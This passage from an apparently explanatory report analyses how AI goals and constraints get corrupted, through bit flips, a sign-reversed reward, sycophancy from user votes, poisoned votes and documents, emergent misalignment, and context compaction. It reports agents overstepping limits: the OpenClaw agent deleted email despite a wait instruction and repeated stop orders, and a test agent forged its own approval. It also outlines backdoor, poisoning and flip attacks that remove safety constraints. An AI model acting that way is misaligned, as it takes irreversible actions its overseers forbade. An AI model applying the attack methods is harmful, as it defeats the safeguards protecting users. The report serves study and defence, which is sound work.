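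These accidents count against the claim that a system can contain accidental corruption by checking itself. The training loss is a form of self-check, and it did not reveal faults that had been altering the weights throughout the run. Ma and colleagues also added checksums to the calculations, but these did not catch the errors reliably. They suggest having a second copy of the model repeat some of the work so that a fault shows up as a difference between the results.

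More recent methods look for signs of trouble first. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) flag suspicious updates and repeat the latest training step. This worked for intermittent faults in models of up to 1.3 billion weights, but a permanent defect might cause the same error again. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that in the forward pass, when the model computes its output, lasting damage came mainly from the part of the network that determines which earlier words are relevant to each word. Their method repeats that calculation and, with two other safeguards, adds 1.65–6.76% to the running time.

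### Language models that depend on a few weights

Hong and colleagues found a promising defence in smaller number formats. When they stored one digit classifier's weights as 8-bit integers, the share of vulnerable weights fell from 49% to zero. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, the part of a floating-point number where one flipped bit can make a weight enormous. To recover the weight, the computer multiplies the integer by a scale, usually the largest weight in the group divided by 127. Flipping the top bit changes the integer by 128, which changes the weight by slightly more than the largest weight in its group.

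Flipping a single bit can make a language model perform worse than random guessing. *SBFA* (2025) describes a search that finds such a bit in Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models, with weights stored in either an 8-bit or a 16-bit format. The altered weight stays within the normal range for its layer, so a check for extreme values would miss it.

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, show that the damage from a flipped bit depends heavily on which bit it is. They used five search methods, each of which picked 64 bits in each of Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They then flipped each bit separately and tested the model on 1,140 multiple-choice questions. In Mistral, 62 of the 64 bits that one method picked cut accuracy by at least half. In Gemma, four of the five methods found no bit that cut it by even 10%. A random flip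 would presumably do even less damage, since all five methods were designed to find bits that matter.

Part of the explanation may be "super weights", individual weights so important that removing one can ruin a language model's output. Hong and colleagues compared the two directions of flip in some image classifiers and found that only flips from 0 to 1 did serious damage, because a flip from 1 to 0 shrinks a weight that was usually small already. Shrinking a super weight could do serious damage, so this pattern may not hold for language models.

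A model's dependence on its super weights doesn't show that its abilities are stored in them, just as a lesion study of the brain doesn't show that a lost ability was located in the damaged part. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports an experiment that trained only these weights in two OLMo models and froze the rest. Accuracy on a science test fell from 60.65% to about 25% in the smaller model and from 73.3% to about 26% in the larger, roughly what guessing would give. Training 8,192 weights worked no better than training 100.

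### Whether a flip can change a goal

Deliberately flipping bits has removed constraints from language models and planted narrow rules in image classifiers, but the accidental faults that Ma and colleagues studied either reduced competence or had little visible effect. None of these experiments convincingly shows that a flip made a language model competently pursue a new goal.

One flipped bit in the refund agent's policy file, which is readable text, could change its limit from 30 days to 70 and leave every skill intact, because the usual encoding stores the characters "3" and "7" as numbers that differ in a single bit. The weights have no comparable bit, since no single number in them represents the limit.

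Damaged language models usually look broken. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the search method that harmed Llama most produced 64 flips, 60 of which made the model answer at least 90% of the questions with something other than A, B, C or D, often a line break. Another method produced at least 14 flips with a subtler effect, making Llama give the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of the questions while reducing its accuracy by less than 10%. This is a bias in how the model answers and hardly amounts to a new aim.

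The best evidence that flipped bits can remove a constraint while leaving a system's skills largely intact comes from PrisonBreak, an earlier attack. According to *SilentStriker* (2025), it bypassed language models' safety mechanisms with fewer than 25 chosen flips and left their overall performance largely intact. Accidental flips are very unlikely to do the same, because the attack needs a particular combination of bits, and a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion of them. *SilentStriker* uses about 50 flips to make a model perform tasks badly while still writing fluently, which hides the loss of competence but doesn't change the goal. *TFL* (2026) likewise finds that most existing flip attacks on language models degrade them or make them broadly wrong, without control over particular outputs.

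Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, make the much stronger claim that flipping one bit led language models to produce harmful text, including "humans should be exterminated" in reply to ordinary questions. But average accuracy in the same group of tests fell to 0.052, compared with 0.573 after random flips, and they describe a comprehensive collapse. Their search also kept a bit only if flipping it produced output that a classifier labelled malicious for at least one of 100 test queries. The harmful text is therefore weak evidence of a changed aim, because the models were collapsing and the search selected for such text.

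Image classifiers are cleaner cases, although their "goal" is only to give the right label. Hong and colleagues found single bit flips that made a model mislabel one chosen picture as a chosen category while reducing its accuracy by less than 5%. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, used Rowhammer on real hardware to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misclassify inputs containing a trigger pattern. A standard accuracy test would not reveal such a rule, because the test pictures don't contain the trigger.

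Planting a backdoor reliably is harder than early results suggested. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that Rowhammer also flips bits the attacker didn't choose, and that these extra flips differ from one memory chip to another. A single unwanted flip in an exponent can wreck the model, so a backdoor that works on one device may fail on the next. Anyone trying to remove a safety constraint with two dozen exact flips would face the same problem, since the extra damage could make the model visibly incompetent and reveal the attack.

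## A reward with its sign reversed, and other corrupted training signals

Bit flips damage a network one weight at a time, and the result usually looks broken. Training adjusts all the weights together in whatever direction the learning signal indicates, so an error in that signal can produce a model that writes well but pursues the wrong goal. OpenAI researchers accidentally produced such a model in 2019 while fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, with human ratings. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works.

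### How OpenAI trained GPT-2 to write cheerfully

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. For each excerpt x, paid labellers saw four short continuations and picked the happiest. The researchers then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each continuation y a score r(x, y), and it treats the probability that a labeller picks continuation b as

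e^r(x, y_b) / Σᵢ e^r(x, yᵢ)

A continuation that scores one point more than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to win.

The score alone makes a poor target. When Ziegler and colleagues let a model maximise an automatic score for positive sentiment without any restraint, it produced strings of pleasant words with no grammar. They therefore subtracted a penalty for departing from the original GPT-2:

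R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model would write y after x, π(y|x) is the same probability for the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes a continuation ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3, and the reward for that continuation falls by about 2.3β. The average of this logarithm over the output of the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

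With the penalty in place, 5,000 human comparisons were enough. Labellers preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

### Two reversed signs

During the project, somebody reorganised the code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that such a mistake would usually produce incoherent text, because −R equals −r + β log(π/ρ), which turns the penalty for leaving the original model into a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. They don't print the faulty code. If each sign had flipped only once, the result would still have favoured gibberish, so the penalty's sign must in effect have flipped twice, once by itself and once as part of R. That leaves

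R_bug(x, y) = −r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

*The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script by the user Writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs the accident in the same way. The script says that a researcher may have deleted a single minus sign, but that OpenAI never revealed the exact details.

The mathematics shows why the text stayed fluent. Ziegler and colleagues give the best possible policy under the intended reward as π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) e^(r/β). Reversing r changes this to ρ(y|x) e^(−r/β). The factor ρ survives, so a continuation that the original model would almost never write remains very unlikely, however well it scores. The table works through four continuations with invented numbers and β = 0.3. (Ziegler and colleagues scaled the scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's text, so a score of −3 is unusually bad.)

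| Continuation | Original probability | Score r | Probability under the intended reward | Probability under the reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 10% | 3 | 99.96% | almost 0 |
| Neutral | 89.9% | 0 | 0.04% | 3.9% |
| Sexually explicit | 0.1% | −3 | almost 0 | 96.1% |
| Gibberish | 10⁻³⁰ | −3 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The explicit text and the gibberish have the same score, but only the explicit text had a realistic chance of appearing.

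The model learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocuous the opening, rather than the gloomy stories one might expect from reversing a preference for happy text. Labellers had been told to treat explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative even when its tone was positive. Explicit text therefore received the lowest scores, which the reversed reward turned into the highest. OpenAI had expressed a goal (write happily) and a constraint (nothing explicit) through a single number, so reversing its sign rewarded the model for writing what the constraint was meant to prevent.

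The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the same account. Both documents suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on a production line stop it. With a similar mechanism, any labeller could have halted the training.

That suggestion implies that labellers saw the explicit text during the run. In some of the project's runs, the researchers kept collecting ratings during training and retrained the reward model 19 times. If this was one of them, honest ratings made matters worse, as Writer points out in the script, because each low rating helped the reward model predict more precisely what people disliked, and the faulty code then steered GPT-2 towards it.

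In the update formula θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), this corruption fits most naturally in the update rule f, because the human ratings were accurate and the reward model that learned from them presumably was too. Restoring an earlier copy of GPT-2 would have removed the explicit text, but the next training run would have brought it back. The accident is also much better evidence than any bit flip that a corrupted goal can leave other skills intact, although a model that only continues passages from books has a "goal" only in a modest sense.

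### Ratings that reward the wrong thing

The same project produced a milder failure without any bug. Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise, using 60,000 comparisons, and the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source. It did this 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96% of comparisons for the posts and 84% for the articles, but the researchers disagreed. They suspected that labellers in a hurry were checking whether a summary copied its source, which is a quick way to check accuracy. Copying did keep the model accurate. The researchers found no false statements in 26 of 30 summaries of posts and 29 of 30 summaries of articles.

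OpenAI had the same problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and changed how the model used memory and recent data.

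Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' votes probably made the flattery worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

A modest change of weights can change which answer gets the higher reward, even if nobody reverses a sign. OpenAI's account gives no weights, so this example is invented. The primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the votes score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the votes have 20%, the frank answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. At 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points.

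OpenAI offers this explanation as an early assessment. It does not report repeating the training without the votes, so exactly how much they contributed is uncertain. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published earlier the same week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Several tests missed the problem. The new model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions. A small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but this trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet no test in the release process measured it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later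 called wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had approved the update but not the flattery, which its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage. The result therefore counts as corruption, even though nobody tampered with anything. The same mechanism misled the refund agent after a five-star rating, but here it affected a product that 500 million people used each week.

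A stranger case shows how engineers can trace such a fault to its source. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so they were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

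OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how engineers looked for the cause. They compared the scores that each reward signal gave to answers to the same task with and without creature words. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit had also spread to responses outside that personality, and OpenAI removed the faulty signal. This habit was harmless, but the method would work equally well for a reward that favoured flattery, as long as someone already suspected that bias.

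### Poisoned votes

Honest votes can distort a model, and malicious users might use votes to distort one on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with no special access, who can write prompts and vote on answers but cannot write the answers. The attacker phrases requests so that the model is about equally likely to give a true statement or a chosen false one, then votes for the false one whenever it appears. The company later trains the model on everybody's votes. The even odds matter because the attacker could not reward the false statement if the model never produced it, and the model would have little left to learn if it always did.

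Hillel and colleagues simulated the training stage with Zephyr-7B, a small open model, using 2,000 rated answers, 10% of which were poisoned. On questions with two possible answers, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time before this training and 65% of the time afterward. The rate at which it chose false financial news rose from 34% to 80.7%. Its scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed.

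The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With the standard dose, the model went back to what it already knew about both the animal and the financial news. Even when Hillel and colleagues poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, false content appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was the exception, with a chosen security flaw in 60% of the model's programs after the standard dose. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it deny something it knows.

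They also tried a second training method and describe its results as comparable, which somewhat overstates them. This method led the model to choose the false claim about 11% of the time on two-choice questions and to write it in 5% of open answers. Commercial systems may also filter votes in ways the experiments did not. A limit on votes per account would easily block an attack that needs hundreds of votes from one user, but it would be less effective if the attacker controls many accounts.

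Hillel and colleagues mixed poisoned votes with up to 100 times as many ordinary ones, and the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. They attribute this to the poisoned examples all pushing the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes concern other things and do little to push it back.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text collected mostly from the public web. Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text. At 0.1%, poisoning a training set of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) would take 260 million tokens, which would be hard to plant on the web unnoticed.

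Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per weight, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

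The measure of success was the rise in perplexity after the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and a rise of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly degraded. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest.

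The implanted behaviour was very narrow. A model that outputs random tokens after a secret phrase has lost its competence in one situation, but its aims have not changed. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining without further fine-tuning. A second behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger, also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

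In the experiment closest to corrupting a goal or constraint, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but included examples in which it complied after a trigger. The number of these poisoned examples again largely determined whether the attack worked, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack removed the constraint only in conversations that contained the trigger. In others, the model still refused harmful requests, and its scores on standard tests were similar to those of a model trained without the poisoned examples. An attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, for instance through a contractor, and researchers know less about how feasible that is.

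Souly and colleagues' results undermine the assumption that adding clean data makes a model safe from a fixed amount of poison. They don't show that 250 web pages can take over a commercial chatbot. The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also don't know whether more complicated behaviours need more documents.

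### Emergent misalignment

The poisoned documents taught models one bad behaviour for one situation. Other training data covers only one task but changes how a model behaves almost everywhere, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and their co-authors first reported it in 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiments and several new ones.

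Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests, as intended. It also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it claimed that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. On eight selected open questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

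The control experiments help to narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on the intention the code seems to reveal. An assistant looks malicious if it adds a security hole to a program without the user's knowledge, but not if the user asked for one as an example.

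Another control used models trained to comply with harmful requests. These models did comply, but they didn't show the same broad misalignment. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, even though they volunteered harmful advice to people who hadn't asked for it. They had lost the general tendency to wish people well while mostly keeping the specific constraint against assisting with harm.

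Other groups have reproduced the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported it in GPT-4o after training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so skimming the data may not reveal the problem. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code lowered the alignment scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large open Qwen models. All of these groups caused the misalignment on purpose, but a company could cause it by accident if it fine-tuned on carelessly written code. Agents that train on their own output can also lose safety behaviour, as a later section describes.

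The effect shows that fine-tuning can change a trained goal even when the data don't mention it. One explanation is that the model already contains patterns for different characters, or "personas", and the training data strengthen a malicious one. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), which reviews this work, researchers have found internal features of this kind that help cause the misalignment, and others have shown that behaving badly in general is easier for the model to learn than behaving badly on only one task.

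It is much less clear whether the fine-tuned models have acquired a new goal. Most of GPT-4o's answers stayed acceptable, and the bad ones shared no evident purpose. A model working towards human enslavement would have little reason to announce it to users. Betley and colleagues call the behaviour diffuse and not directed at a goal. The GPT-2 model that produced sexually explicit text, by contrast, pursued one easily described target in every reply.

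The behaviour is also uneven. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question, measured before the narrow training, could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Some of the misalignment may therefore depend on what the model had already learned about each topic, which makes a single overall rate hard to interpret.

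*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites a further objection, that training on only narrow data is a poor stand-in for full training and that experiments should mix in benign examples. Mixing does make models look better, but *Conditional misalignment* (2026) suggests that the improvement can be misleading. After training on insecure code mixed with benign examples, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 appeared aligned on the standard questions. When a standing instruction set the conversation in a programming context, the models gave misaligned answers again, and did so more often when insecure code made up more of the training data.

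### How each corruption could have come to light

In all these cases, some ordinary measure of quality looked fine. The last column of the table lists both checks that worked and checks that probably would have.

| Corruption | What looked normal | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed reward in GPT-2 | Fluency of the text | Run a few obviously good and bad passages through the full reward code; read samples during training |
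| Flattery in GPT-4o | Fixed test questions and users' votes | A test for sycophancy; more weight on expert testers' doubts |
| Poisoned votes | General-knowledge scores | Look for many similar votes from the same accounts |
| Poisoned documents | Behaviour without the trigger | Inspect the data and its sources; search the finished model for triggers |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | Skill at the trained task and refusal of openly harmful requests | Ask unrelated questions, including some that resemble the training data |

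The reversed reward would have been the easiest fault to catch, because a single explicit passage with a high reward would have exposed it before training began. But the training system could not have caught it by monitoring its own success. The faulty code calculated the reward, so the run presumably scored well. GPT-4o's trial with users had a similar weakness, because its result depended partly on the votes that had contributed to the fault. Like the silent processor errors, these accidents count against Crowder and colleagues' claim about self-checking, at least when the check and the training depend on the same signal.

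Deliberate poisoning is harder to find because the attacker can choose a behaviour that the usual tests miss. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), reward models trained on poisoned comparisons favoured the attacker's texts, but ordinary evaluations barely revealed it. Ordinary test questions also miss a backdoor that needs a secret phrase, just as ordinary tests missed the backdoors in image classifiers.

Emergent misalignment involves no secret phrase, but a test can still miss it if the questions are in a different format from the training data. In one of Betley and colleagues' experiments, a model told to be evil wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on them without the instruction. The misalignment was strongest when questions had the same format as the training data. The researchers also tracked a Qwen model through training and found no simple point at which stopping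 early would keep the skill being trained and avoid the misalignment.

Those sequences often included numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, which an inspector might have spotted. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports a stricter version of the experiment. A GPT-4.1 model made misaligned by training on insecure code generated number sequences, and the researchers discarded every sequence containing any of 34 suspicious numbers. Training on the remainder could still make another model misaligned. An inspector would have had no evident reason to reject the remaining sequences without a record of which model had written them.

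## An instruction lost from working memory: the OpenClaw inbox deletion

Faulty rewards and poisoned data change a model's weights, but an agent can also lose a constraint while its weights, files and tools stay unchanged, because the text in its context window is temporary. This is probably what happened in February 2026, when an AI agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, although she had told it to ask first.

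### Yue's account and the screenshots

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can connect to services such as email. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, her agent ran on a Mac mini and was already archiving old email from some of her accounts when she asked it to check another inbox. She asked for suggestions on what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the same routine had worked on a test inbox for weeks, and she had come to trust it.

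Willison (2026) describes the screenshots Yue posted of what followed. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. It was running commands on her mailbox, including a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February except emails on its keep list. She told it at 6:01 not to do that, at 6:02 to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03, in capitals, to stop. The agent carried on, and a comment in one of its commands read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended the agent's processes there. Her post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Fortune (2026).

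Nobody has independently established how much email she lost. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a mass deletion. The Daily Star's report gives a figure of "hundreds" of emails, which came from the agent itself. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which relies on a single news report, says only that the agent "attempted to delete" her emails.

### How a summary can drop a rule

Yue blamed compaction, in which a shorter summary replaces a long working record to fit the context window. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process.

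Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe how most coding agents do this:

1. The program that runs the agent tracks how full the context window is. At a threshold, often 90–95% of the window, it pauses the work.
2. It asks the model to summarise what it has done so far.
3. It discards the conversation and starts a new one, which contains the standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue.
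4. The agent carries on until the window fills again. The next summary then draws on the previous one.

The summaries are very short. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compacted records of about 100,000 tokens and found that the record was on average 182 times as long as its summary, which implies a summary of about 550 tokens. Longer records had only slightly longer summaries. In one set-up, the average summary was 672 tokens for a record of 10,000 tokens and 857 for one of 100,000, so it had much less room for each sentence of the longer record.

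Suppose the supervisor asks the refund agent to go through 400 open requests and list the ones it would approve, but pay nothing until she says so. Each request takes 500 tokens, and the program compacts the record when it reaches 90,000 tokens, after about 180 requests. The model then writes this summary: "Task: work through 400 refund requests. 180 reviewed, 120 qualify, list saved to file. Next: continue from request 181 and complete the qualifying refunds."

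| In the window before compaction | In the summary | Another copy |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Yes | The list of open requests in the shop's order system |
| Progress so far | Yes | The agent's saved file |
| Details of each request | No | The order system |
| "Pay nothing until I say so" | No | None |

The agent can look up everything it has lost except the supervisor's rule. When the program prompts it to continue, paying the 120 refunds looks like the next step. The progress figures are correct, and nothing in the context window shows that a rule is missing.

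A rule lost in a bad summary is harder to trace than one altered in the standing instructions. Comparing the files with their approved copies would reveal the alteration but not the loss, because the supervisor gave her rule only in conversation.

The loss of the rule counts as corruption by the definition used here because the supervisor didn't intend to withdraw it, even though the program worked as designed. Crowder and colleagues expected constant refreshing to protect a system's memory from accidents, but in this case the loss was caused by compaction, which is a way of refreshing working memory.

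### How much compaction explains

The screenshots and posts show Yue's instruction, the agent's commands and her orders to stop. The claim that compaction removed the instruction is an inference, though a reasonable one from somebody who knew the set-up. As Willison describes them, the screenshots don't include the compaction summary, which would show whether the instruction was kept.

The agent's "keep list" fits her explanation. The agent still had results from earlier work but acted as if nobody had told it to wait, as you would expect if a summary had kept its progress and left out the instruction. But the list is also consistent with the agent still seeing the instruction and disregarding it, since it would have had a keep list in that case too.

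When Yue questioned the agent afterwards, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to The Daily Star. This reply seems to contradict her account, but it is weak evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that she asked what had happened in light of her specific orders, so her question had probably put the rule back into the context window, and a language model can easily claim to remember something it has just read.

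Compaction is a poor explanation for the agent's response to Yue's orders to stop, because those orders were at most a few minutes old. OpenClaw may not have passed them to the model until a series of commands had finished, or the model may have given them less weight than the task. Tom's Hardware quoted readers who said that OpenClaw has a built-in command triggered by the word "stop" on its own. If they were right, Yue's messages may not have triggered it because they contained other words.

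### Re-creating the inbox

Wang and colleagues re-created the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a test mailbox of 460 emails. They told the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until instructed. The program compacted the record once, when the record passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then said "continue" or something similar, but never approved a deletion. Wang and colleagues produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, using a different phrase each time, for a total of 100 sessions.

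The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted email afterward in 30 of the 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary omitted the rule (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 whose summary kept it (8%). This comparison is weaker than 100 sessions would suggest, because those 25 sessions came from only five summaries. In one session, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten of them.

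When the scripted user repeated the rule immediately after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. Losing the rule therefore accounts for much of the problem, but an agent can also break a rule it has just read.

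Chen (2026) isolated the effect of the missing rule more directly in *Governance Decay*. Each of the nine scenarios begins with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then does routine work until somebody asks for something the rule forbids. Across seven models, agents broke the rule in 0% of runs when they could see the full record and in 30% after compaction. Without any rule, they took the forbidden action in 47% of runs.

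For one model, GLM-5.1, Chen also wrote a summary that left out the rule, and the model broke the rule in 60% of runs. When Chen added the rule to the same summary, the model didn't break it in any run. GLM-5.1 usually preserved rules in its own summaries. It broke them in only 7% of runs when it worked from these, but in 53% when it worked from summaries by a DeepSeek model. A model that follows rules when it writes its own summaries may therefore break them if its operator has another model write the summaries to save money.

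After compaction, violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Because of their training, models often follow general safety rules even when the instruction is missing from their context, but training does not teach them a rule about one person's inbox.

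Every scenario in Chen's test ended with a request that would break the rule, and Chen deliberately forced the summaries to be short, so the 30% isn't an estimate of how often agents fail in ordinary use. Raising the summary limit from 15 words to 300 increased the share of rules that survived from 23% to 88%.

### Longer tasks and real conversations

Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on jobs that took hours. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild an existing program without copying the original, using the internet, or submitting work derived from the original. These three rules appear once, in the first message. The summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65.

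Salle and colleagues say the rise occurs because each summary draws on an earlier one and nothing restates a lost rule. But the average for later summaries includes only runs that lasted long enough to produce them. If models that compact often also write worse summaries, the average would rise even if runs lost no more rules as they went on. The models did differ greatly, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73.

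Test scores would not have revealed the loss. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction happened early or late, because they could find the goal and their progress in saved files. In Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so they did not show that losing the rules led to cheating. They suggest that cheating may even cause the rules to be lost, because an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary.

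They also examined 44 real coding sessions in which people gave an agent 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries that followed preserved 81% of the constraints. They omitted only 6.2% of those about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Yue's instruction to wait for approval would belong to one of the last two groups.

Wang and colleagues report a far lower survival rate, averaging 17%. They inserted constraints into long records and had mostly smaller, open models summarise the records. Many of these were stitched together from separate conversations, and a constraint from one conversation may well look irrelevant among a hundred others. In a more natural test, which used constraints that people had written in requests for software fixes, no method preserved more than 28.6%. The rate depends on the model and the material,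 so neither 17% nor 81% is a general figure.

Whether a constraint survives summarisation also depends on its position. With one summariser, 36% of constraints survived when they came at the start of a long record, 57% in the middle, and 80% at the end. If a user states a rule once and then lets the agent work for hours, the rule ends up near the start of the record, where this summariser was most likely to drop it.

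### The history as a second copy

In *Don't Lose the Thread*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an entry in working memory is wrong rather than missing. They built an agent with two memory tools. One lets the agent write down its plan and the facts it has verified. The other clears the conversation and restarts the agent with only its standing instructions, the original question and these notes.

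The researchers took successful runs on GAIA, a set of research questions that often require web searches, and altered the notes by hand. The result depended on when they did this:

- When they changed the plan just after the agent had written it, the agent adopted the false plan without objection and followed it to the end.
- When they changed a fact several steps after the agent had verified it, the agent often noticed, because the search results that supported the true version were still in the conversation.
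- When they changed a fact that the agent had stored before a reset, it never recovered.

This was a small qualitative test without error rates, so "often" and "never" describe only the cases tried. Still, the pattern makes sense, because the conversation had served as a second copy of the facts. Suppose the refund agent's notes list a returned parcel as arrived, but the warehouse report earlier in the conversation lists it as not yet arrived. The agent can't tell from the conflict which record is right, but it can see that something is wrong and ask the warehouse again. After a reset, only the false note remains. At the start of a job, the agent doesn't yet have a second copy of the plan, so nothing contradicts a plausible false plan.

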